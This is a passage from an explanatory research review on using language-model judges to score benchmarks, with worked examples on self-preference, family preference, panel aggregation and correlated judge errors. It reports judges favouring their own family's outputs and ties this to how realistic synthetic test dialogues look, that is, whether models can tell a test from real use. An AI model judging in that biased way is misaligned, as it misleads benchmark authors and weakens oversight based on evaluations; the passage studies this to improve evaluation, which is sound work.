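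When Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same family's answers in this way, all four showed a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Two people also independently compared some of the answers, and adding their verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

Current models seem to favour their relatives too. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This figure includes the judges' rankings of their own answers, and Ansari and colleagues caution that they can't separate the two effects. But if the judges had favoured only themselves, including their rankings of the other family member would have roughly halved the average, to about 0.6. It stayed at 1.27, which implies that they also ranked the relative more than one place higher than outside judges did, provided both averages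 give the eight models equal weight.

### Why would a judge favour familiar text?

One proposed cause is that judges like text they find easy to predict. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given all the tokens before it. Low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 4 if every token had a probability of one quarter.

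Awuni and colleagues found figures close to those. The typical answer from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 to the judge, compared with about 4 for the typical answer from another family. When they controlled for this familiarity, their estimate of family preference fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. A shared idea of what makes a good answer could make an answer both easier to predict and more highly rated. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

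Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. For nine judges whose probabilities they could read, they took the most familiar quarter of all outputs and recalculated self-preference within it. The ratio was 1.48 on the programming benchmark, 1.03 on the medical one and 0.94 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't account for the programming result, and little or no self-preference remained on the other two benchmarks. The less familiar quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for us to learn much from them.

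A judge might also favour its own work because it recognises it. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming benchmark, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A judge may be more willing to claim code that looks correct to it, and it will also pass that code when it is wrong.

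Ansari and colleagues' result with the names revealed counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which judges favour their own work because they know whose it is. If that were the reason, revealing the names should have strengthened the effect. They suggest that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning like their own. A shared style would also explain why the preference extends to related models, and it would lower perplexity, so these explanations overlap a good deal.

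### When a study finds no self-preference

Some judges show little self-preference or even the reverse, and some of these results look solid. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's ratio of 0.71 on the medical chats barely changed when Pombal and colleagues revised how they decided which answers were correct.

The same change also overturned another null result. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was one of the five judges whose majority vote defined the correct answer, so its own leniency had helped set the standard. Its ratio was exactly 1.00, which looked perfectly fair, but rose to 1.26 when the researchers took its family out of the vote.

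A judge's settings can matter as much as the standard. With default settings, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratio on IFEval was 0.98. When the researchers explicitly set how much it should reason before answering, the ratio was between 1.55 and 1.63 at every level they tried. A benchmark author who had checked this judge only with default settings could have then used it with a set reasoning level and not noticed the bias.

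Other studies are too small to show whether a judge favours itself. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with strong self-preference and with the opposite. Averaging over judges can also hide an effect. In one analysis of the medical chats, Pombal and colleagues found an overall self-preference close to zero, partly because judges that favoured themselves cancelled out those that marked themselves down.

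The choice of measure can also hide bias. In the medical study, Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. Its answers were among the weakest, so it still ranked its own above a competitor's only 30.2% of the time, and that figure alone would not suggest favouritism.

Ansari and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed about 114 comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 65% where fair judging would produce 50%. On the same assumptions, detecting a preference of 6.7 points, the average that Awuni and colleagues found, would take nearly 600 comparisons. These comparisons must be independent. Menon's 300 per scenario type reused the same few transcripts, which is enough to detect a large order effect but not to measure a family preference of this size.

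Awuni and colleagues' own figure may be too low for a related reason. They counted a pair as a tie whenever the judge's choice changed with the order, which happened in more than half of all pairs. In the consistent pairs, the preference was 21.1 points. They warn against treating this as the true value, because those pairs are not a representative sample.

### Which way does the bias run for realism?

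All of this evidence on self-preference and family preference comes from judges deciding whether an answer was good. The same causes may work against each other when judges decide whether a conversation looks like real use.

If one Claude model wrote the joiner's messages and another judges them, the judge may rate the phrasing as natural because it would have predicted the same phrasing. The two models probably also share assumptions about how a hurried tradesman types, so the judge may miss the generator's mistakes, much as GPT-5 missed the faults in its own code. Both effects would raise the realism score.

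A judge model that recognises its own style in an answer to a medical question may rate the answer highly. Recognising its style in a message supposedly from a joiner would instead lower its rating of how routine the conversation looks, because the style is good evidence that no joiner wrote the message.

The wording of the question probably affects whether a judge favours or penalises conversations from its own model family. A judge rating a situation's plausibility on a rubric has no reason to look for signs of machine writing, but a judge told that one of two conversations is synthetic does. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in paired comparisons than when judges marked one output at a time, and they suggest that seeing two outputs together helps a judge identify its own. If they are right, a judge that favours its family on a rubric could penalise it in the paired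 comparisons used for a realism win rate.

The direction is even harder to predict because the generator and the target model each write part of the conversation, and either may belong to the judge's family. A reply that sounds machine-written isn't evidence of a test, since a model also writes the replies in real use. But judges may treat it as evidence anyway. In Li and colleagues' study, the target model's style affected the judges' verdicts.

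The closest evidence on dialogue comes from a second part of the medical study. Ansari and colleagues had the same eight models play a physician in 200 simulated consultations. A Mistral model, which belonged to no judge's family, always played the patient. The judges ranked their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear change between two turns and eight. Self-preference therefore appears in conversations as well as in single answers. But the judges were assessing clinical quality, and they scored only the physician, not the simulated patient, who is the counterpart of the joiner.

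Hathidara and colleagues had judges score the user's side of the conversation for realism. They found that some close rankings depended on the judge. Judges favoring models from their own family would produce this result, but so would ordinary disagreement or noise.

A suitable experiment would cross generators with judges. Suppose two generators each write a set of dialogues, and a judge from each family compares both sets with the same real conversations. The realism win rates might be:

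| | Dialogues by generator A | Dialogues by generator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge from family A | 30% | 30% |
| Judge from family B | 45% | 25% |

A researcher who used only the judge from family A would conclude that the generators were equally realistic, while one who used only the judge from family B would conclude that generator A was far better. In this invented case, generators win less often when the judge is from their own family, with an average win rate of 27.5% compared with 37.5% when the judge is from the other family.

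The researcher needs all four numbers to see this. In Awuni and colleagues' study, every judge had the same amount of support to divide between the candidates, so no judge could be strict with all of them. That let them compare judges on one family's answers at a time. In a comparison with real conversations, a strict judge can give every generator a low win rate. If the researcher looked only at generator A's dialogues, they couldn't tell how much of the 15-point gap between the judges came from strictness and how much from family preference.

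Without such an experiment, a benchmark author whose only judge comes from the generator's family doesn't know whether to adjust the realism score up or down. Choosing a judge from an unrelated family avoids the family effect, but the score still depends on how strict that judge is and what it has learned about how a joiner writes.

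## Why use judges from several model families, and how are their verdicts combined?

Benchmark authors can add judges from other developers so that a realism score doesn't depend on one judge's strictness and model family. There are several ways to do this, and each protects against a different problem, though papers describe them in similar words.

If GPT-5.4 wrote the 500 dialogues like the joiner's, cross-family judging means having one model from another family, such as Gemini, score them all. This keeps the judge from favoring its own family's writing, but the scores still depend on how strict that one judge is.

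The panel's GPT, Claude and Gemini models each score every dialogue independently, and the author pools their scores into one number. Pooling makes the result depend less on any one judge, though one of the three is related to the model that generated the dialogues.

An author can also publish one judge's score and have a second judge score some of the same dialogues to see whether the result changes. This second-judge check gives readers an idea of how large the main judge's bias is, but it doesn't remove any of that bias from the published score.

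Some benchmarks use judges from several model families to decide whether the target model answered well, but only one model to decide whether the conversations look real.

### Where judge panels came from

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a panel of three small models from different developers could replace GPT-4, then the usual judge, in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all long since superseded. Researchers had already combined several large judges in paired comparisons.

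In the question-answering tests, each judge read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then marked the model's answer correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict was final. In another test, the judges compared models' answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. The judges scored each comparison on a five-point scale. Three judges often had no clear majority on this scale, so Verga and colleagues averaged their scores.

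The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of simpler questions. On one of them, Natural Questions, its agreement beyond chance was 0.763 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. On the Arena prompts, its ranking of models correlated with the public's ranking at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

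Verga and colleagues also compared each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the human estimate. The differences varied least for the panel (standard deviation 2.2) and most for GPT-3.5 (6.1). On one set of harder questions, each judge overrated its own answers more than any other judge overrated them.

Much of the panel's advantage came from GPT-4's poor performance on this task rather than from pooling. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on Natural Questions, and on another set it slightly beat the panel. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's main benefit was consistency. It came first or second on every set, so nobody had to know in advance which single judge would do well.

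These judges scored answers, not the realism of dialogues. In the question-answering tests they had a reference answer to check against, but there is no reference for how a joiner would type. The Arena test is a closer parallel because it had no answer key, but its judges still chose the better answer rather than the more realistic one.

### Mean, median or majority vote?

The mean is the sum of the judges' scores divided by the number of judges. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. Suppose three judges score the joiner's dialogue on a 5-point scale, and judge A, which belongs to the generator's family, scores it 0.6 points higher than it otherwise would.

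| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally strict judges, no family preference | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.4 |
| Same judges, A adds 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.60 | 3.4 |
| Judges of different strictness, no family preference | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.53 | 3.4 |
| Same judges, A adds 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.73 | 3.8 |

The mean keeps 0.2 of the 0.6 in both cases. More generally, if r of the k judges share a preference of size b, the mean keeps

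(r ÷ k) × b

so a panel of four with two judges from the generator's family would keep half of their preference.

The median is less predictable. It removes the preference when the judges are equally strict, but leaves 0.4 points of it when their strictness differs, because the extra points make judge A's score the middle one. People often choose the median because a single extreme score has little effect on it, but a family preference of 0.6 isn't extreme and can easily fall within the ordinary differences between judges.

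A majority vote combines verdicts such as "routine" and "test" instead of scores. With three judges, a biased judge can change the result only when the other two disagree. Suppose judges B and C disagree about 20% of the dialogues, so judge A decides those. If judge A would call half of them routine without bias, but its
preference for its own model family raises that to 80%, the share of the benchmark that passes rises by 6 percentage points. Voting also discards the size of any disagreement. A dialogue that two judges find convincing passes whether the third finds it absurd or only slightly unconvincing.

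The choice between averaging the judges' win rates and having them vote on each pair also affects a realism win rate. If three judges each prefer the synthetic side in 40% of pairs, their mean win rate is 40%. If they vote and their choices are independent, the synthetic side wins 35% of pairs. If they always made the same choice, both methods would give 40%. A paper that reports a panel's win rate therefore needs to state which method it used.

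### Putting the judges on the same scale

Judges can differ in both strictness and how much of the scale they use. An author can adjust for both by standardising each judge's scores before pooling them:

standardised score = (score − that judge's average) ÷ that judge's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the judge's scores spread around its average. If a strict judge averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score of 3.0 becomes +1. If a lenient judge averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its score of 3.8 for the same dialogue becomes −1 because it is below that judge's average, even though it is higher than the strict judge's score.

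When every judge scores every dialogue, the ranking by mean score depends on how widely each judge's scores vary, not on how strict each judge is overall. If one judge uses the whole scale and two others give nearly every dialogue between 3.8 and 4.2, the first judge largely decides the ranking. Standardising each judge's scores gives all three equal influence, which is an improvement only if the small differences in the other two judges' scores reflect real differences between the dialogues.

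Standardised scores always average zero, however artificial the dialogues are, so an author can't use them alone to show that a benchmark looks real. The batch has to include real conversations, and the result is the gap between the synthetic and real averages. Standardising doesn't remove family preference from that gap, because the related judge adds 0.6 to the synthetic dialogues' scores and nothing to the real ones.

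### Should the related judge stay on the panel?

In the example with equally strict judges, leaving out judge A gives a mean of 3.4 and removes the family preference completely. That seems clearly better than keeping 0.2 of it, but the author loses a third of the readings.

Suppose each judge's score for a single dialogue also has a random error of about 0.8 points, and the judges' errors are unrelated. (They often aren't, which makes extra judges less useful.) The typical error of the mean is then 0.50 points with all three judges, including the 0.2 from family preference, and 0.57 without judge A. An author deciding whether to discard one dialogue would therefore do slightly better with judge A included. Over 500 dialogues, the random errors nearly cancel out but the preference doesn't, so the typical error of the average is 0.20 with judge A and 0.03 without it. The benchmark's headline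 score should therefore exclude judge A.

The excluded judge's score is still worth publishing separately, because a judge may penalise its own family's style instead of favouring it, which could make it the best detector on the panel. With only two judges left, a vote can end in a tie.

Leaving out related judges can make comparisons between generators unfair, because different judges then score each generator. Suppose families A, B and C each supply one generator and one judge, and all three generators write equally realistic dialogues. Judge A scores 0.5 points low, judge B scores accurately and judge C scores 0.5 points high. If only the two unrelated judges score each set, generator A's dialogues come out 0.25 points too high and generator C's 0.25 too low. Generator A then looks half a point better than generator C only because its dialogues were scored by judge C rather than the stricter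 judge A. If all three judges had scored everything and each had added 0.6 for its own family, every set would have gained the same 0.2 and the comparison would have been fair. Authors who leave out related judges can avoid the problem by having every judge also score the same real conversations and comparing each judge's scores for the generated dialogues with its scores for the real ones.

### A panel whose winner depended on the judge

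*Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a pooled panel to judge synthetic therapist-client conversations. Seven open models each generated a set, playing both roles, and the researchers added an existing set written by GPT-4o. The judges were Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four have since been replaced by newer models.

The judges scored the conversations themselves. They gave the therapist up to 18 points for skill, the client up to 8, and the conversation as a whole up to 10. The score out of 10 covered fluency, staying on topic, avoiding tedium, naturalness and realistic dynamics, so realism was only part of it. The prompt also told the judges that the dialogue was synthetic. These are the scores out of 10 for the five sets with the highest averages:

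| Who wrote the dialogues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command A | 9.90 | 9.95 | 9.60 | 9.50 | 9.74 |
| Nemotron | 9.90 | 9.96 | 9.46 | 9.31 | 9.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.82 | 9.78 | 9.43 | 9.33 | 9.59 |
| Gemma 3 | 9.91 | 9.69 | 9.41 | 9.03 | 9.51 |
| GPT-4o | 9.64 | 9.74 | 9.37 | 9.09 | 9.46 |

The Gemini judge ranked Gemma, Google's open model, first of the eight sets, while the other judges ranked it fourth or sixth. This looks like family preference, although Gemma's lead on this score was only about 0.01, within the variation between repeated runs. Its lead on therapist skill was clearer, at about 0.1 points out of 18.

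Averaging the judges' verdicts puts Command A first. Two judges ranked it first, but both were GPT-4o models, so counting first choices by family leaves Command A, Nemotron and Gemma tied with one each. The mean is more robust here, because Command A still comes first if the two GPT-4o judges count as one.

Every judge ranked the GPT-4o dialogues fifth, including the two judges from GPT-4o's own model family. Excluding related judges would have removed half of this panel to prevent a preference that doesn't appear in the rankings.

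Pooling also can't correct a leniency that every judge shares. Two psychotherapists scored therapist skill in 35 of the dialogues and gave an average of 14.1 out of 18, while the panel gave 16.4. The experts also ranked Nemotron's conversations next to last overall among the seven models, although all four judges had placed them in their top three. The experts read only five dialogues per model, so their ranking is uncertain, but averaging four judges who all rated Nemotron highly couldn't have revealed the disagreement.

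### The same dialogues, scored by another family

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of simulated work meetings in which two people seem to agree but have understood each other differently. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialogues and also judged them, scoring each for naturalness from 1 (clearly machine-written) to 3 ("Could pass as a real meeting transcript"). Dialogues that didn't get full marks for naturalness and three other criteria went back for one rewrite, and Liu and colleagues discarded any that fell short again.

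GPT-5.4 had therefore given every surviving dialogue a 3 for naturalness. To check for self-preference, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the 300 test dialogues again, and it gave an average of 2.63. If all its lower scores were 2s, it gave 37% of the dialogues less than full marks. Two doctoral students also rated 60 of the dialogues and gave an average of 2.39, compared with Gemini's 2.60 on the same 60.

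Self-preference can't explain the whole drop from 3 to about 2.6. Some dialogues probably passed because GPT-5.4 happened to score them high that time, and any second scoring would rate those lower. Scoring the final set again with GPT-5.4 would have shown how much of the drop came from these chance high scores.

The remaining 0.21-point gap between Gemini's scores and the students' is a tenth of the scale's range. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the known tendency of judge models to overrate text written by language models. If they are right, switching to another family removed GPT-5.4's bias toward its own writing but not a bias toward model-written text that both families share. The students may also have been stricter, and the study did not score any real meeting transcripts for comparison.

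The researchers also report that Gemini's and the students' naturalness ratings never differed by more than one point on any dialogue. But the scale runs only from 1 to 3, so a judge that always answered 2 would also stay within one point of the students.

### When the extra families judge only the answers

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants encourage unhealthy attachment, for example through flattery or by presenting themselves as human. Of its 969 opening messages, 322 came unchanged from real ChatGPT users. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the other 647 from real messages.

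Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the assistants' replies, then repeated the judging with GPT-5.4 and with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on using Claude as the judge, but the violation rates might, since a stricter judge could raise them without changing the order.

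Claude Opus 4.6 alone judged whether the rewritten messages were realistic. It ranked each rewrite alongside three real messages by how likely a person was to have written them, and the rewrite passed unless it came last. A judge ranking at random would have passed three quarters of the rewrites. Claude had also written about a third of the rewrites it judged.

Seven members of the research group then tried to tell which message in each pair was real and which was a rewrite. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed Claude's filter and 36% when it had failed. Guessing would give 50%, so unless there were very few pairs, the readers noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that people couldn't tell the two apart. The filter also made little difference, since readers usually mistook even the rejected rewrites for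 real messages.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, tested 17 assistants in conversations with a simulated user. They state that the simulated user, the assistant and the judge must all come from different model families. In their main results, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro both played the user and judged the replies. Two of the assistants were also Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

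The judge scored the target's replies for qualities such as empathy, not the realism of the conversation. To check its scores, Gong and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 46 of the dialogues. The second judge's scores averaged 11 to 13 points lower than the first's on a scale from 0 to 100. Gong and colleagues describe the gap as a general offset that does not change the rankings.

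The individual results don't fit that description well. The DeepSeek judge's empathy score was 61 points lower than the Gemini judge's for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 31 points higher for Gemini 3 Flash, which a constant difference in strictness can't produce. Family preference doesn't explain the results either, since the Gemini judge gave the Gemini model the lower score. With only about four dialogues for each combination of model and user type, chance may account for much of this, and the check is too small to show whether the ranking depends on the judge.

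*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did use people to assess realism. Its benchmark, MANTA, tests whether assistants keep to a position on animal welfare when a user argues against it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the opening scenarios, another Claude model filtered them, and four experts then rated a sample of 40. The sample averaged 4.12 out of 5 for realism and 4.58 for sounding human.

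Judge models scored only the target's answers. A Claude Sonnet model judged six of the seven targets, and GPT-5.4 judged Claude Opus 4.7 so that no Claude model would judge another. This cross-family judging replaces one bias with another. Claude Opus 4.7's score now differs from the others partly because a different judge gave it.

Luong and colleagues had three experts score 40 of the Claude Opus 4.7 conversations. The automated scores for holding to a position were 0.27 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no matching figure for the Claude judge, but if that judge's scores were only 0.10 too high, the change of judge gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 0.17 advantage over every other model. Having GPT-5.4 also score a sample of the other six models' conversations would have shown how much to subtract.

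## How much independent evidence does a panel provide?

If three judges all call the joiner's dialogue routine, a reader will probably trust the verdict more than if only one had. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the judges tend to be wrong about the same dialogues, because three judges that share all their mistakes provide no more evidence than one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

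The classic argument for voting is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing correctly. If p is above one half, a majority vote is correct more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Suppose three judges each read a synthetic conversation next to a real one and correctly pick out the synthetic one 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

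0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and nine such judges would reach 90%. The gain comes from pairs on which one judge errs and the other two outvote it. If the judges always err on the same pairs, no mistaken judge is ever outvoted, and a panel of any size stays at 70%.

When p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority vote less accurate. If the generator writes so smoothly that each judge mistakes the synthetic conversation for the real one in 60% of pairs, a majority vote of three independent judges will be wrong in 64.8% of pairs, and a majority vote of nine will be wrong in 73%.

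### The effective number of judges

Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and identical mistakes. The usual measure is the correlation of the judges' errors, r, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no clue to another's and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. (In the previous section, r stood for the number of judges that shared a preference.) For two judges with the same error rate e,

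r = (share of items both get wrong − e²) ÷ (e × (1 − e))

If two judges each misidentify 30 of 100 pairs and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 9 pairs. If both are wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors, r, is (0.18 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43.

The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel:

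effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of k judges' errors has variance (v ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of n independent judges' errors has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

Nine judges provide as much evidence as two independent judges when 1 + 8r = 4.5, which gives a correlation r of about 0.44. As the panel grows, the effective number of judges approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ r, which is about 2.3 at this correlation.

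| Judges on the panel | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.44 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The judges did language inference on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and their most common answer counted as correct.

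| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than independent judges would have. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure of 0.44 comes from a further check on RewardBench, where the same nine judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt. There they provided as much evidence as 1.99 independent judges, and the best judge again beat the panel's vote, scoring 95.5% to the panel's 92.7%.

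On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong about fewer than one. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. A dialogue that every judge on a panel calls routine could therefore be a fairly obvious test.

Some items are so hard that any group of judges will get them wrong together. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and simulated independent voting within each group. Difficulty then explained 6.8% of the MNLI gap with three difficulty groups and 13.5% with ten. These figures may be too low, because an item that people find easy can still be hard for a model. Some of the judges' errors are also debatable, since for 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, fewer than half the people had chosen the answer labeled correct.

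Human labels aren't fully independent by this measure either, because people also err together on ambiguous items. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, still about twice the figure for the models.

Mixing model families made the judges only slightly more independent. Two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93. A mixed panel could still dilute judges' preference for text from their own family, which the experiment couldn't have detected because people had written the sentences.

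More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and inferring each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, but the best result closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

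### Asking the same model several times

A cheaper panel uses one model, which answers the same question repeatedly with some randomness in its replies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested such panels with models from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families. The judges chose the better of two answers on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and on a broader set called PandaLM.

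On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes are worth about 1.0 judges in the first case and 1.3 to 1.4 in the second. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. (Independent errors would have made it worse, at about 43% with five votes, because it started below one half.)

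Yang and colleagues then tested whether a corrected version of Condorcet's calculation predicts the accuracy of these panels. The original gives a judge the same chance of being right on every item, while the corrected version lets that chance vary around the judge's average accuracy, p, with r setting how widely. When r is near 1, the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the rest, so asking again changes little. The chance follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1 ÷ r − 1.

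For the three judges that are each right 70% of the time, this calculation with an r of 0.44 gives the majority an accuracy of 71.8%, so voting adds 1.8 points instead of 8.4.

On the same-model panels, the correction reduced the typical error in predicted accuracy from 7.8 points to 0.8 on LLMBar and from 9.3 to 0.4 on PandaLM, compared with the calculation that assumed independence. The corrected predictions were always within 2 points of the observed accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues estimated r from the votes of the same panels, so the close fit supports the form of the correction but doesn't show that it can predict the accuracy of an untested panel.

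Panels that mixed different models also fell short of the prediction for independent judges. Yang and colleagues don't report a correlation for these panels or test the corrected formula on them, so Kohli's figures are more useful for a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Stronger judges and larger panels

More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right in 91% to 93% of cases, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68) because the judges made few errors. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same pairs.

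The errors of the strongest models and the small ones were almost uncorrelated (0.07), so adding the five small judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. Choosing a panel to maximise the effective number can reduce accuracy, because it measures how much judges repeat each other, not how accurate they are.

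Hossain and colleagues also found that researchers commonly treat each judge's vote as a separate observation, a statistical mistake that is worse when judges are correlated. With ten judges and 100 pairs of answers, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of random samples, while treating each pair as one observation did so in 52%. A benchmark author with 500 dialogues and three judges has 500 observations, and a confidence interval based on all 1,500 votes will be too narrow.

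In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested the formula's predicted ceiling with a much larger panel. They ran 32 judges on Kohli's three datasets and got effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. They also compared the spread of the judges' answers with that of the 100 human labels, and found that the 32 judges came about as close to the human distribution as two to four randomly chosen people would.

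Li, Yu and Li gained a modest 0.1 to 1.1 points of accuracy by choosing panel members more carefully. For panels of five or seven, they started with the most accurate judges and replaced one or two with weaker but less redundant ones. They selected and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

### Which errors does averaging remove?

A judge's score for a dialogue can be wrong because of random error, a bias towards the judge's own family, or a bias that all the judges share. Adding judges affects each of these differently. In the earlier example, each judge has a typical random error of 0.8 points, and a related judge adds 0.6. Suppose that every judge, related or not, also adds 0.5 points for fluent machine-written prose.

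| Panel | Random error for one dialogue | Family preference in the mean | Shared bias in the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The related judge alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Three judges, one related | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Nine judges, one related | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Using a panel divides the random error by the square root of the number of judges and the family preference by the number of judges, but it doesn't reduce the bias that all the judges share.

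Random error nearly cancels out over 500 dialogues even with one judge, so a panel improves a benchmark's average score mainly by diluting family preference. The author would still report a realism score at least half a point too high, whether the panel had one, three or nine judges.

The effective number can also miss a shared bias completely. Correlation measures whether the judges' errors rise and fall together from one dialogue to the next, and adding 0.5 to every score doesn't change that. Nine judges could have an r of 0, count as nine independent judges, and all be half a point too generous. If the bias were larger for some dialogues than others, such as the more polished ones, it would raise r and the formula would partly reflect it.

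Kohli's results include a shared bias of this uneven kind. On 26 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges missed, the judges mainly found a contradiction where people had found none, although "contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items.

A shared preference for machine-written prose is the bias that matters most for realism, because it would raise the score of every synthetic conversation, whichever model family the judges came from. The evidence for this bias is weak. In Liu and colleagues' study of simulated meetings, a judge from outside the generator's family still rated the dialogues as more natural than two students did, but the students may just have been strict. There is also evidence of the opposite bias. All nine models that Needham and colleagues tested in 2025 answered "test" too often, and a panel with that bias would make a benchmark look less realistic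 than it is.

Evidence from other kinds of scoring suggests that judges' agreement with one another is a poor guide to their agreement with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that in all seven of its panels that scored text on graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that averaging five judges instead of using one brought the scores closer to people's. But where the judges shared an idea of quality that differed from people's, adding more judges only brought the average closer to that shared idea.

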